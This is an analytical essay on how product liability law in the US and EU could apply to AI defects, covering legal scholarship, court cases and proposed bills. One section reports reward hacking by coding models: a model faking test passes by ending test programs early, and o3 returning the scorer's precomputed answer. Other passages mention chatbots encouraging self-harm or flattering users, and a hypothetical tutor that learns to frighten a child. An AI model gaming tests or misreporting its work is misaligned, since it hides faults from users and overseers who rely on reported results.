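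Age would be less of a problem for someone suing over a chatbot, since software doesn't wear out, although the developer may have updated it. Inspection would be harder, because the model stays on the developer's computers, whereas Coates had her car. The model may also be out of service by the time of the trial. The user could argue that it is as unavailable to her as a scrapped airbag. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would address this problem by requiring developers to keep test results and logs of a model's behaviour for at least six years. A court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them.

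### The perfection tax

In July 2026 Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argued that judging malfunctions by manifest intent works badly for AI. His argument has four steps:

1. Engineers specify an airbag by physical triggers, such as a sudden drop in speed. If a crash doesn't set off the triggers and the airbag stays folded, it has met its specification, so it has not malfunctioned even if the passenger is hurt.
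2. Developers specify an AI safeguard by its result, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". The developer's manifest intent is then the safe outcome itself.
3. Every harm that the safeguard was meant to prevent is therefore a departure from manifest intent, and so a malfunction.
4. The developer is strictly liable for every miss, however careful it was and even if nobody could have prevented the failure.

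Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax", because a company pays for falling short of perfection at something it could have left undone.

His remedy is to return to consumer expectations, which the Restatement (Third) treated as "a redundant relic", according to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. He reads section 402A as a kind of warranty against malfunctions that frustrate consumers' expectations. Unlike an ordinary contract warranty, it applies even if the company tries to disclaim it and even if the injured person bought nothing from the company. A court would ask whether the safeguard was more dangerous than consumers would expect after an adequate warning about its inherent dangers. People who know that a filter sometimes fails don't expect it to catch everything, so a single miss would not prove a malfunction.

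### A good filter and no filter

In an invented example, two companies run chatbots of the same size, each of which would give 10,000 harmful replies a year without a safeguard. One in ten of those replies would injure someone, at a cost of $1 million per injury. One company spends $20 million a year on a filter that stops 99.9% of the harmful replies, though its specification requires the filter to block all of them. The other company has no filter and has stated no goal.

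| | Company with the filter | Rival without one |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies that reach users | 10 | 10,000 |
| Injuries | 1 | 1,000 |
| Liability for departures from manifest intent | $1 million | Nothing |
| Liability under risk-utility balancing | Nothing, if no better filter was worth its cost | $999 million, for the injuries a filter would have prevented |
| Liability under Geistfeld's test | Probably nothing, if it warned users that the filter can miss | Up to $1 billion, if users expect a filter |

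If manifest intent were the only standard, adding the filter would raise the company's liability from nothing to $1 million, even though it prevented 999 injuries. The exploding bottle case is different because a bottler that inspects its bottles more carefully has fewer explosions and pays less.

The tax would rarely persuade a company to go without a filter, because injured users can also sue over the design. The filter and its one failure cost $21 million, far less than the $999 million the rival without a filter would owe under the risk-utility test. The incentive to have a filter is weaker where design claims are hard to prove. If only one in a hundred of the rival's victims could afford the experts and won, the rival would owe about $10 million, and going without a filter would be cheaper.

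Companies would more likely keep their filters and write less ambitious rules. The specification could say that the filter blocks any reply it scores above 0.9 for danger. A harmful reply that scored 0.8 would then comply with the specification, although the software and the injury would be the same. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.4 Thinking broke the Model Spec 13% of the time. If each violation were a manufacturing defect, OpenAI could be liable for any resulting injury, however careful it was. Its lawyers would then have good reason to ask for a shorter, vaguer Model Spec.

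Risk-utility balancing gives companies much less reason to do this, because the wording of a rule doesn't change what a safer design would have cost. An ambitious rule could still help an injured person's case a little, as evidence that the company thought better behaviour was achievable. Under a consumer-expectations test, a rule's effect depends on whether consumers hear about it. A promise in an advertisement raises expectations, as Tesla's did, while a sentence in a long specification that few customers read probably doesn't.

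### Which document is the specification

Geistfeld's second step is the weakest, because AI safeguards often have both a goal and a mechanism. A filter, for example, is meant to block harmful replies, but it works by comparing a score with a threshold, much like an airbag's trigger. A judge has to decide whether the goal or the mechanism is the intended design.

When Judge Bloom dismissed the manufacturing defect claim in the Autopilot case, she in effect judged the emergency braking by its design rather than by Tesla's broader goal. Tesla presumably wanted its cars not to hit parked vehicles, but it had designed the braking to do something narrower. If other judges reason this way, companies will seldom face strict liability for manufacturing defects in safeguards with clear operating rules.

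The argument is stronger for a language model's own behaviour. OpenAI described the behaviour it wanted from ChatGPT and trained the model towards it. No engineer wrote a threshold for when the model should stop agreeing with a distressed user, so the written description may be the closest thing to a blueprint.

### A faulty copy or a faulty design

Even then, a model that breaks the rules probably doesn't have a manufacturing defect. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI malfunctions probably don't qualify, because courts generally understand a manufacturing defect as a flaw in one particular product rather than the whole line. Everyone who uses a given version of ChatGPT uses the same model, so a tendency to encourage self-harm would not be a manufacturing defect, though a damaged file on one server would be.

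This is probably right, although the number of faulty copies isn't enough to settle it. If a factory used the wrong steel for a year, every truck it made that year would depart from the design in the same way. Someone could similarly treat the written rules as the design and training as the manufacturing, so that every copy of a badly trained model would be a faulty product of a good design.

Coding models show why this comparison is strained. Developers often train them by rewarding code that passes automatic tests, and some learn to pass without doing the work. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that a model in training had learned to end the test program early, so that the tests appeared to succeed without running. In June 2025 METR described how OpenAI's o3, which was supposed to speed up a program, instead found and returned the answer that the scoring system had already calculated. When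 METR later asked o3 ten times whether such cheating fitted the user's intentions, it answered no every time. One of the training runs behind the model that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 also reinforced complicated cheating.

AI researchers call this reward hacking. The developer wanted working code, so if the plan is what the developer wanted, the model departs from it. But the developer set up the training to produce a model that scores well on those tests, and it did. In that sense, the model was built as designed, and the fault is in the design.

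A practical way to choose between these descriptions is to ask whether the fault would recur if the developer repeated the process. A bottler's next bottle will almost certainly have no crack, but a developer who repeats the same training with the same tests will probably get another model that cheats. The remedy is to change the tests or the rewards, which are design choices, so courts should usually treat reward hacking as a design defect. A fault that appeared in one training run out of ten would be different, because the same design would normally have produced a good model.

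Suppose a model wrote software for a hospital's drug pump and faked a pass on the safety tests, and a patient received an overdose because the tests had never really run. To prove a design defect, the patient would have to show that better tests or closer monitoring of the model's training were practicable, or that users expect a reported pass to mean that the tests ran. She could show either without the developer's written rules. The second should be easy to show, since a fake pass hides the faults that a test is supposed to reveal.

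If trained behaviour counts as design, section 2(a) no longer applies, which removes much of the extra liability that developers take on by setting themselves high standards. But section 3 also covers design, so a court could still infer a defect from the failure of a safeguard that the developer evidently meant to work.

### Warnings that excuse too much

Geistfeld's remedy depends heavily on warnings, and a company can warn about almost anything. He distinguishes warnings from disclaimers, so a notice that the company accepts no liability would have no effect. But a warning such as "this filter may fail to block harmful content" reads much like a disclaimer and is just as easy to write.

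A warning can be good evidence of what counts as a malfunction. FDLI's *Black v. DJO Global, Inc* (2022) discusses a woman who suffered a second-degree burn from a medical device. She had no expert to support her manufacturing defect claim and wanted to rely on the malfunction theory, but burns were a known risk listed on the label. If a device can burn people while working properly, a burn alone is weak evidence that something went wrong. Likewise, if a filter misses one harmful reply in a thousand, a single miss is weak evidence that it malfunctioned.

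The warning should therefore excuse only the danger it describes. Users who have read that the invented filter misses about one harmful reply in 1,000 have no reason to be surprised by ten misses in 10,000, but they would have good reason to be surprised by 1,000. A court should not call a vague notice adequate, because it gives users nothing to compare the filter's performance with. Developers can often measure such rates before release, though the rates may change once users start looking for ways around the filter.

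Even an accurate warning does little for two groups. A distressed 15-year-old may read that the filter sometimes fails and still be unable to protect himself when it does. Bystanders, such as a man whose deluded brother attacks him with a chatbot's encouragement, never see the warning. Risk-utility balancing would help both groups, because a warning does not excuse a developer from providing a better filter that was worth its cost.

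The Future of Life Institute's bill relies less on warnings. A court would consider whether a model's safeguards were "reasonably robust" against foreseeable attempts to get around them, and how well the developer had tested and monitored the model. The bill would void terms of service that waive claims under it. The developer could not defend itself by showing that the model had acted contrary to its design.

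This last rule prevents a developer from escaping liability because the model broke the rules. Unlike the perfection tax, it doesn't make every broken rule a defect. The company with the 99.9% filter could still argue that its safeguard was reasonably robust. However, the bill also keeps each state's existing law of manufacturing defects, so a claimant in a state that follows the Restatement (Third) could still try the argument that worries Geistfeld.

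### The history of section 402A

Geistfeld supports his remedy by arguing that the drafters of section 402A were concerned with malfunctions that disappoint consumers, whatever the cause. Many scholars think the drafters were concerned only with manufacturing defects, which would mean that a product's departure from its intended design was always central to the rule.

Pushaw (2025), in *The Original Understanding of Strict Products Liability*, defends the more common view, set out by George Priest in the 1980s, that the drafters wanted only to simplify claims over manufacturing defects and that courts later extended the section to designs and warnings. Priest also checked the 40 cases that William Prosser, the section's main author, had cited as evidence of a trend towards strict liability. Only three clearly supported it, and another five possibly did. In the other 32, courts had let people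 who had no contract with the maker recover for negligence or breach of an implied warranty. The warranty cases fit Geistfeld's account fairly well, though they don't show what the drafters intended.

A judge could accept his remedy without settling this. The greater obstacle is that about half the states have dropped or restricted the consumer expectations test for designs, as Clune found. But Henderson and colleagues observe that courts everywhere let people use a malfunction to prove a defect, and that consumers' expectations still matter in those cases. A court in a risk-utility state could therefore use Geistfeld's test for malfunctions without changing its rule for designs.

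Henderson gives a reason to doubt that the test would change much. He argues that reasonable consumers can expect only a reasonable design with reasonable warnings, which leads back to the risk-utility test. This is persuasive for a filter that misses one reply in 1,000, because few people have a view about what miss rate is acceptable, but less so for a chatbot that urges a user to kill himself, which jurors can recognise as a failure without any figures.

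### Negligence with a head start

Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, would treat malfunctions as a matter of negligence. If a model did something clearly unacceptable, such as encouraging suicide or supporting a psychotic user's delusions, the injured person could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless. The developer could still win by persuading the jury that it had taken reasonable care. In a stronger version of the proposal, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had.

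He defines a malfunction in two ways. One is behaviour that would be a serious crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. The other is behaviour that violates a user's or third party's clear expectation of safety. Neither definition refers to the developer's rules, so a company would not increase its liability by writing ambitious rules. The second definition also counts the expectations of bystanders, which the consumer test may not.

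He argues against strict liability partly because some disasters would be too large for any company to pay for. He imagines a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The other is more profitable but carries a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might save the company by convincing a jury that it had been careful.

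Gabriel Weil, another law professor, favours strict liability because some harms may come from behaviour that current science can't predict or prevent. He argues that no court could then name a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model with such a large remaining risk can itself be careless. He is right in principle, but he concedes that courts sometimes dismiss such claims, and jurors may find it harder to fault a whole release than the lack of a particular safeguard.

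His proposal would also leave some injured people without compensation. In the invented example, the one person injured despite the 99.9% filter would probably recover nothing, because the company had been careful. Under manifest intent she would receive $1 million, a small cost for a company that prevented 999 other injuries. Strict liability was originally meant to spare people like her from bearing such losses alone. The best objection to paying her is that it would affect how companies write their rules, but that objection would not apply if the law compensated her for some reason other than the broken rule.

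Other writers would move further from strict liability. Zachary Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, opposes a single strict rule for all AI because a treadmill with AI is much less dangerous than an AI demolition robot. He would rely on existing negligence and product liability law, with special legislation for potential catastrophes. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* suggests that AI systems could negotiate contracts dividing the risks between developers and their business customers, in exchange for protecting developers from tort claims. A contract could state and price the filter's error rate, which would solve the problem of ambitious rules. Under this proposal, the contracts would also provide compensation for bystanders, who would have no part in negotiating the amount.

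### The American Law Institute's project

The American Law Institute began a project on civil liability for AI in October 2024, with Geistfeld and later Ramakrishnan drafting it as reporters. It covers only bodily injury and property damage, so it would exclude the harm to Mark Walters's reputation and most of the harm to the people in Grok's images. The Institute chose "principles" instead of a restatement because, as Geistfeld explained in The ALI Adviser, there were not yet enough court decisions to restate.

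The two reporters disagree about the best basis for liability. Geistfeld would keep strict liability but limit it to malfunctions that disappoint properly warned consumers. Ramakrishnan would rely mainly on negligence, though he is open to strict liability for the most egregious failures. Neither would make a company liable just because its model broke the company's written rules. Their articles don't represent the Institute's position. Its advisers were due to discuss a draft on June 26, 2026, according to the American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, but only members and participants can read the drafts. Even the finished principles will not bind any court, so a judge might still treat the rules a developer publishes today as the blueprint for its product.

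## The European rule on the safety people are entitled to expect

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a product is defective if it does not provide "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or the safety that the law requires. This single definition covers faulty manufacturing, faulty design and missing warnings, so a European court would not have to decide whether a badly trained model has a manufacturing defect or a design defect. Liability is strict, as it is under section 402A in the United States.

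A directive sets out changes that EU member states must make to their own laws. This one replaces a 1985 directive that had a very similar definition of a defective product, so older court decisions about what people are entitled to expect are still useful.

### Software, dates and damage

The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet, and even if the company charges nothing. Free and open-source software is exempt only if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. In California, the families suing OpenAI are still arguing about whether software is a product.

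Information, however, is not a product. In a 2021 case under the old directive, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot that gave the same advice would fall somewhere between a newspaper and a machine. An injured user would probably do best to complain about the software rather than the advice, for instance by arguing that its training rewarded guessing. Megan Garcia similarly complained about the design of Character.AI, not the ideas in it.

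The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The text originally said December 9, which left products first sold on that day under neither directive, and the EU corrected it in May 2026. A chatbot already on sale stays under the old rules unless the company substantially modifies it, which makes it a new product from the date of the change. Both updates and an AI system's continued learning can count as substantial modifications. Where product safety rules set no other threshold, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and change or increase the danger. An update that made a chatbot far more flattering might qualify.

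Only people can claim, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health
- damage to property, unless its owner uses it exclusively for work
- destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses for work

The last item would help the user whose spreadsheet macro deleted whole rows, if the rows held household accounts and there was no free way to restore them. It wouldn't help a clinic that lost its appointments. A woman whom Grok undressed in an image could claim if a doctor diagnosed her with depression as a result, but not for the humiliation or the invasion of privacy alone. Hugging Face would recover nothing under the directive, but it could still sue under other national laws, which the directive leaves in place.

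### Which states are ready

The 27 member states have until December 9, 2026 to pass the necessary laws, and several will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), published less than four months before the deadline, listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed a new act in October, and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) describes it as the first comprehensive revision of German product liability law since 1989. Austria published a draft that month, but five days before the deadline the government had not sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a bill in November that would start the rules on January 1, 2027 (Riksdag, *Civilutskottet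 säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026).

Delay matters because an injured person generally can't directly rely on a directive against a private company. Until Austria passes its new act, its courts will have to apply the old one, reading it in line with the directive as far as the old act's wording allows.

States may not make the rules stricter or more lenient, with a few exceptions. The main exception concerns a defence for makers who prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Germany keeps this defence for most products, while Finland will continue to exclude it, according to Reed Smith.

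### What people are entitled to expect

A court must consider all the circumstances, and Article 7 lists nine of them. According to the recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles, the standard is the safety that the public at large, rather than any particular person, is entitled to expect.

Foreseeable use is one of the nine factors, and it includes some misuse. The recitals mention the behaviour of children and of people who lose concentration while operating machinery. George McGee, who reached for his phone while Autopilot was steering, fits the sort of lapse in concentration they describe. Calling Adam Raine's use of ChatGPT "unintended" would also do little to help OpenAI. It is less clear whether criminal use counts. For the rule on obvious malfunctions, the recitals limit foreseeable behaviour to what is "lawful and readily predictable", and making sexual images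 of children is predictable but unlawful.

Another circumstance is the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its release. Under the recitals, people can legitimately expect makers to design software to prevent hazardous behaviour. A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour therefore remains liable when that behaviour causes harm, even if the company did not intend it.

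Courts must also consider the specific needs of the people the maker intends the product for. The needs of the lonely 15-year-old who expects a chatbot to keep his secrets therefore count, even though his expectations may not reflect them.

A product that lacks the safety required by law is defective, whatever the public expects. Courts also consider other relevant safety requirements when deciding what safety people are entitled to expect. A product can comply with the rules and still be defective, and compliance is a complete defence only if the rules themselves caused the defect.

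The list also bears on Geistfeld's worry that a company with a nearly perfect filter would pay for every miss. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, a court must consider any failure to do so. This is less severe than automatic liability for every miss, because the failure is one circumstance among several. However, a warning that the filter sometimes fails would protect the company less than under Geistfeld's own proposal, because under the recitals a warning cannot make a defective product safe.

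Two provisions favour developers. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so an injured user could not win just by showing that Gemini 4 Carbon gives fewer false answers than the chatbot she used. A recall or withdrawal, such as that of ChatGPT's flattering update, is relevant evidence of a defect but does not create a presumption of one.

### Neither the user's view nor the maker's plan

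The word "entitled" bases the standard on what users may rightly expect rather than what they actually expect. That distinction is also the usual reply to the charge that an expectations test is circular. The European definition states it outright, whereas American courts have had to read it into the word "expect". The definition leaves open the harder question of how much safety people are entitled to.

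The maker's intentions matter only indirectly. Courts consider the product's intended purpose and how the company presented it to the public, so they would consider Tesla's choice of the name Autopilot but not what its engineers privately meant the braking system to do.

Under the directive, a product that relies on the internet and becomes unsafe when the connection fails may be defective. A driver who got frostbite after the navigation app stranded her in the snow could therefore cite the county road's lack of mobile reception as part of her case, and nobody would need to establish what information the app had.

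### Heart devices that had not failed

In 2015 the Court of Justice decided how the definition applies to a product that might be faulty but has not been shown to be. Boston Scientific's predecessor, Guidant, had sold pacemakers with a seal that could gradually decay, draining the battery without warning. It had also sold implanted defibrillators with a magnetic switch that could stick and stop them from treating an irregular heartbeat. Surgeons replaced the devices of several German patients. The patients' health insurers sought compensation from Boston Scientific, but nobody had proved that those particular devices were faulty.

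The court held that proof of a defect in the individual device was unnecessary. Patients who depend on such a device are particularly vulnerable, so they are entitled to expect an especially high level of safety. If devices in the same group or production series have a potential defect, a court may treat each one as defective. The maker also had to pay for replacement operations needed to remove the danger. For the defibrillators, the German courts still had to decide whether switching off the magnetic function would have been enough.

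This is the closest that product liability comes to researchers calling a model "misaligned" before it has hurt anyone. The new directive's recitals adopt the first part of the ruling, giving life-sustaining devices as an example of products that create high expectations. The ruling should suit AI models well, because every copy of a given version is the same. If one user proved that a version of a medical chatbot was defective, a court could accept that the next user's copy was too.

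The ruling is less useful for claiming compensation. The heart patients needed surgery to escape the danger, but most people can just close a chatbot, so a user who has suffered no injury would usually have nothing to claim.

### Infected blood and a broken hip

Judges in two English cases under the 1985 definition disagreed about whether the cost of making a product safer affects what people are entitled to expect.

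*A v National Blood Authority* (2001) concerned 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period no test could find it in a particular bag. Mr Justice Burton held that the infected blood was defective. The public was entitled to expect clean blood and had never accepted the risk, because nobody had told them about it. He considered it irrelevant that the blood service could not have avoided the infections, or that society needed the blood. He thought considering what the producer could have done would bring negligence back into a law meant to replace it.

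In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a steel part of an artificial hip broke about three years after surgeons fitted it. Mr Justice Hickinbottom held that it was not defective. He thought a court could hardly judge how much safety people are entitled to expect without considering a product's benefits, and that the cost and practicability of a safer design could also be relevant. Another English judge largely followed him in a 2018 case about metal hips. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had also weighed costs against benefits in a 2009 case about car airbags that went off without a collision.

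The two judges would reach different verdicts on the invented chatbot with no safeguard against encouraging self-harm if the safeguard cost more than the harm it prevented. Hickinbottom could take that cost into account and might well find the chatbot safe enough without the safeguard. Burton would ignore the cost and consider whether the public knew and accepted that the chatbot sometimes encourages self-harm. Few people would accept that, so the developer would probably lose.

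Burton's approach suits infected blood better than it suits a language model. An infected bag differed from the other bags, so the public could expect it to be like them, as with an exploding bottle. When every copy of a model behaves the same way, a court needs another way to set the expected level of safety, and it is difficult to do that without considering what was achievable. Hickinbottom's approach is more workable for design faults, but it brings the European test much closer to American risk-utility balancing.

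The new directive doesn't resolve the dispute. Its list of circumstances leaves out cost and avoidability, as the 1985 list did, but the list is open-ended. The Court of Justice may eventually have to decide, but its ruling would not bind English courts because the United Kingdom has left the EU.

### Making the case easier to prove

The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Once she has made her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, subject to limits that protect trade secrets. It must then presume that the product is defective in any of these cases:

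- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule that exists to prevent this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes the link between them. Another rule, particularly suited to AI, applies where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite the disclosure. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI system works to show that proof is difficult. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

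This would probably have helped the Raines prove what would have happened without ChatGPT, which is one of their hardest problems. A German court might accept that the chatbot was a likely cause, although OpenAI could still respond with evidence of the Raines' son's earlier suicidal thoughts.

Under Article 13 of the directive, a third party's conduct does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. In the Autopilot case, Tesla owed only its 33% share of the compensation. Under the directive, it would have owed the full amount and could have tried to recover McGee's share from him. But the directive has no provision for punitive damages, which made up most of the American award.

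A company can defend itself by arguing that nobody could have discovered the defect. This is judged by the most advanced knowledge available, not by what the company itself knew. For software that the company can still update, that can include knowledge that became available after release. Dario Amodei has remarked that nobody knows precisely why a model does what it does. That would be a weak basis for this defence, because a company can discover that a chatbot encourages self-harm without knowing why it does.

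### A tutor that learns to frighten

Suppose that in January 2027 a company releases a chatbot in Germany that tutors children aged eight to eleven in arithmetic. The chatbot learns from each child which messages lead to longer practice. With one nine-year-old, it gradually learns that warnings about falling behind her classmates work best. After four months she can hardly sleep, and a doctor diagnoses her with an anxiety disorder.

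The company meant the tutor to encourage practice, and it did, though nobody there wanted it to frighten anyone. The girl assumed that teachers talk like this, and her parents were pleased with her marks. So we learn little from her family's actual expectations, and whether the tutor did what the company intended depends on whether we consider the goal or the method.

The tutor is more clearly defective under the European standard, because the public is surely entitled to expect that a tutor for young children will not learn to frighten them. It was foreseeable that a nine-year-old would believe the warnings and keep going, and the company had chosen a design that changed with use. A notice to parents that the tutor "adapts its tone" would not make it safe.

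The company could not escape liability by proving the tutor was harmless when it was released, because the fault arose in software it still controlled. It would also struggle to show that nobody could have discovered the problem, since it could have simulated four months of lessons. Its best argument might be that the warnings improved most pupils' marks. Burton would disregard this. Hickinbottom could consider it, but a rule against threatening messages would probably have had very few drawbacks.

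Causation would be harder to prove, because children become anxious for many reasons. The parents could ask for the girl's conversation records, and if the company refused a court order to disclose them, the court would presume a defect. They might also argue that the company broke the EU's AI Act, which bans AI systems that exploit children's vulnerability in ways likely to cause significant harm. It is uncertain whether a court would treat that ban as a product safety rule.

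The girl's claim would not depend on a separate law for AI. The European Commission proposed one, the AI Liability Directive, to help people prove that a company had been at fault, but later withdrew it. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission was still defending the withdrawal in October 2026.

### The American bills

American legislators have several proposals for writing a standard into statute, and none of them adopts entitled expectation.

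The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and let people sue under federal law. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it on September 29, 2025, and it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products*, an injured person could sue over careless design, careless warnings, a broken promise about the product, or, under strict liability, a product that is unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse.

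To win a claim for careless design, the claimant would have to prove that there was a reasonable alternative design, as under the Restatement (Third), unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill does not define this phrase. A court might apply it to an app that exists only to undress people in photographs, since asking a claimant to propose a better version would seem odd. As Congress Docket describes the bill, the requirement to prove an alternative applies to the carelessness claim, so she might also avoid it by relying on strict liability.

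In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compares AI to a toy car that breaks and injures a child. The comparison is a good argument for treating AI as a product, but it is less helpful for defining a defect. A toy car that breaks isn't working as its maker intended, while a chatbot that flatters people may be doing what its training rewarded.

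As written, Illinois Senate Bill 3590, the *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), is more favourable to developers. The bill, introduced on February 5, 2026, would require an injured person to prove that the developer was careless, that a practical alternative design existed, and that the developer knew or should have known of the danger. A product would be presumed not defective if the company had documented its testing and taken several other precautions, although the injured person could rebut this. Existing Illinois claims would remain available unless they directly conflict with the bill.

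The bill has two useful ideas. It defines "design" to include unexpected skills and behaviours, so courts would not have to decide whether training is design or manufacturing. It also covers financial and reputational injury and emotional harm, which would include the harm to Mark Walters and to many of the women in Grok's images.

The bill's drafting needs work, however. Read literally, it requires a claimant to prove all three of a careless design, a careless warning and a broken warranty, because they are joined by "and". It also requires her to prove that the developer *did* account for foreseeable uses, which would help the developer. The legislators presumably meant that any one of the three would be enough, and that the claimant must prove the developer did not account for foreseeable uses.

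The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, offers state legislatures two model bills. Its product liability bill, summarised in the institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), would declare the most powerful AI models to be products. It would keep each state's own test but add factors such as safety testing and human control. The institute argues that developers control the design and training but use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms.

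The other bill, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would drop the requirement of a defect. A developer would be strictly liable if its model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, did $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. The harm could come from one event or add up over any 12 months. Families of people who died after using a chatbot might therefore qualify together, if they could show that the same model caused 100 deaths within 12 months.

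| Proposal | What makes a developer liable | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Carelessness, a broken promise or an unreasonably dangerous product | Introduced in the US Senate |
| Illinois SB 3590 | Carelessness, with a practical alternative design | Introduced in the Illinois Senate |
| Institute's product liability bill | Each state's existing test, with added factors | Model for legislatures |
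| Institute's catastrophe bill | Causing catastrophic harm, with no defect needed | Model for legislatures |

The best argument for the catastrophe bill is that victims can't prove a defect when all the evidence is inside the company. But the European approach deals with the same problem less drastically, through disclosure and presumptions, and it also helps people hurt in ordinary accidents. Ramakrishnan's objection applies too, since a company that any disaster would bankrupt has little financial reason to prefer a smaller disaster. Developers can argue against the other bills that uncertain liability will lead them to make their systems refuse too many harmless requests. That risk is real under an undefined phrase such as "manifestly unreasonable", and smaller where jurors must take the downsides of refusals into account.

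Members of Congress have also made narrower and broader proposals. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy want developers and operators of AI agents to be liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his party and the White House. Another draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). It could displace a law like the one proposed in Illinois before any court had applied it.
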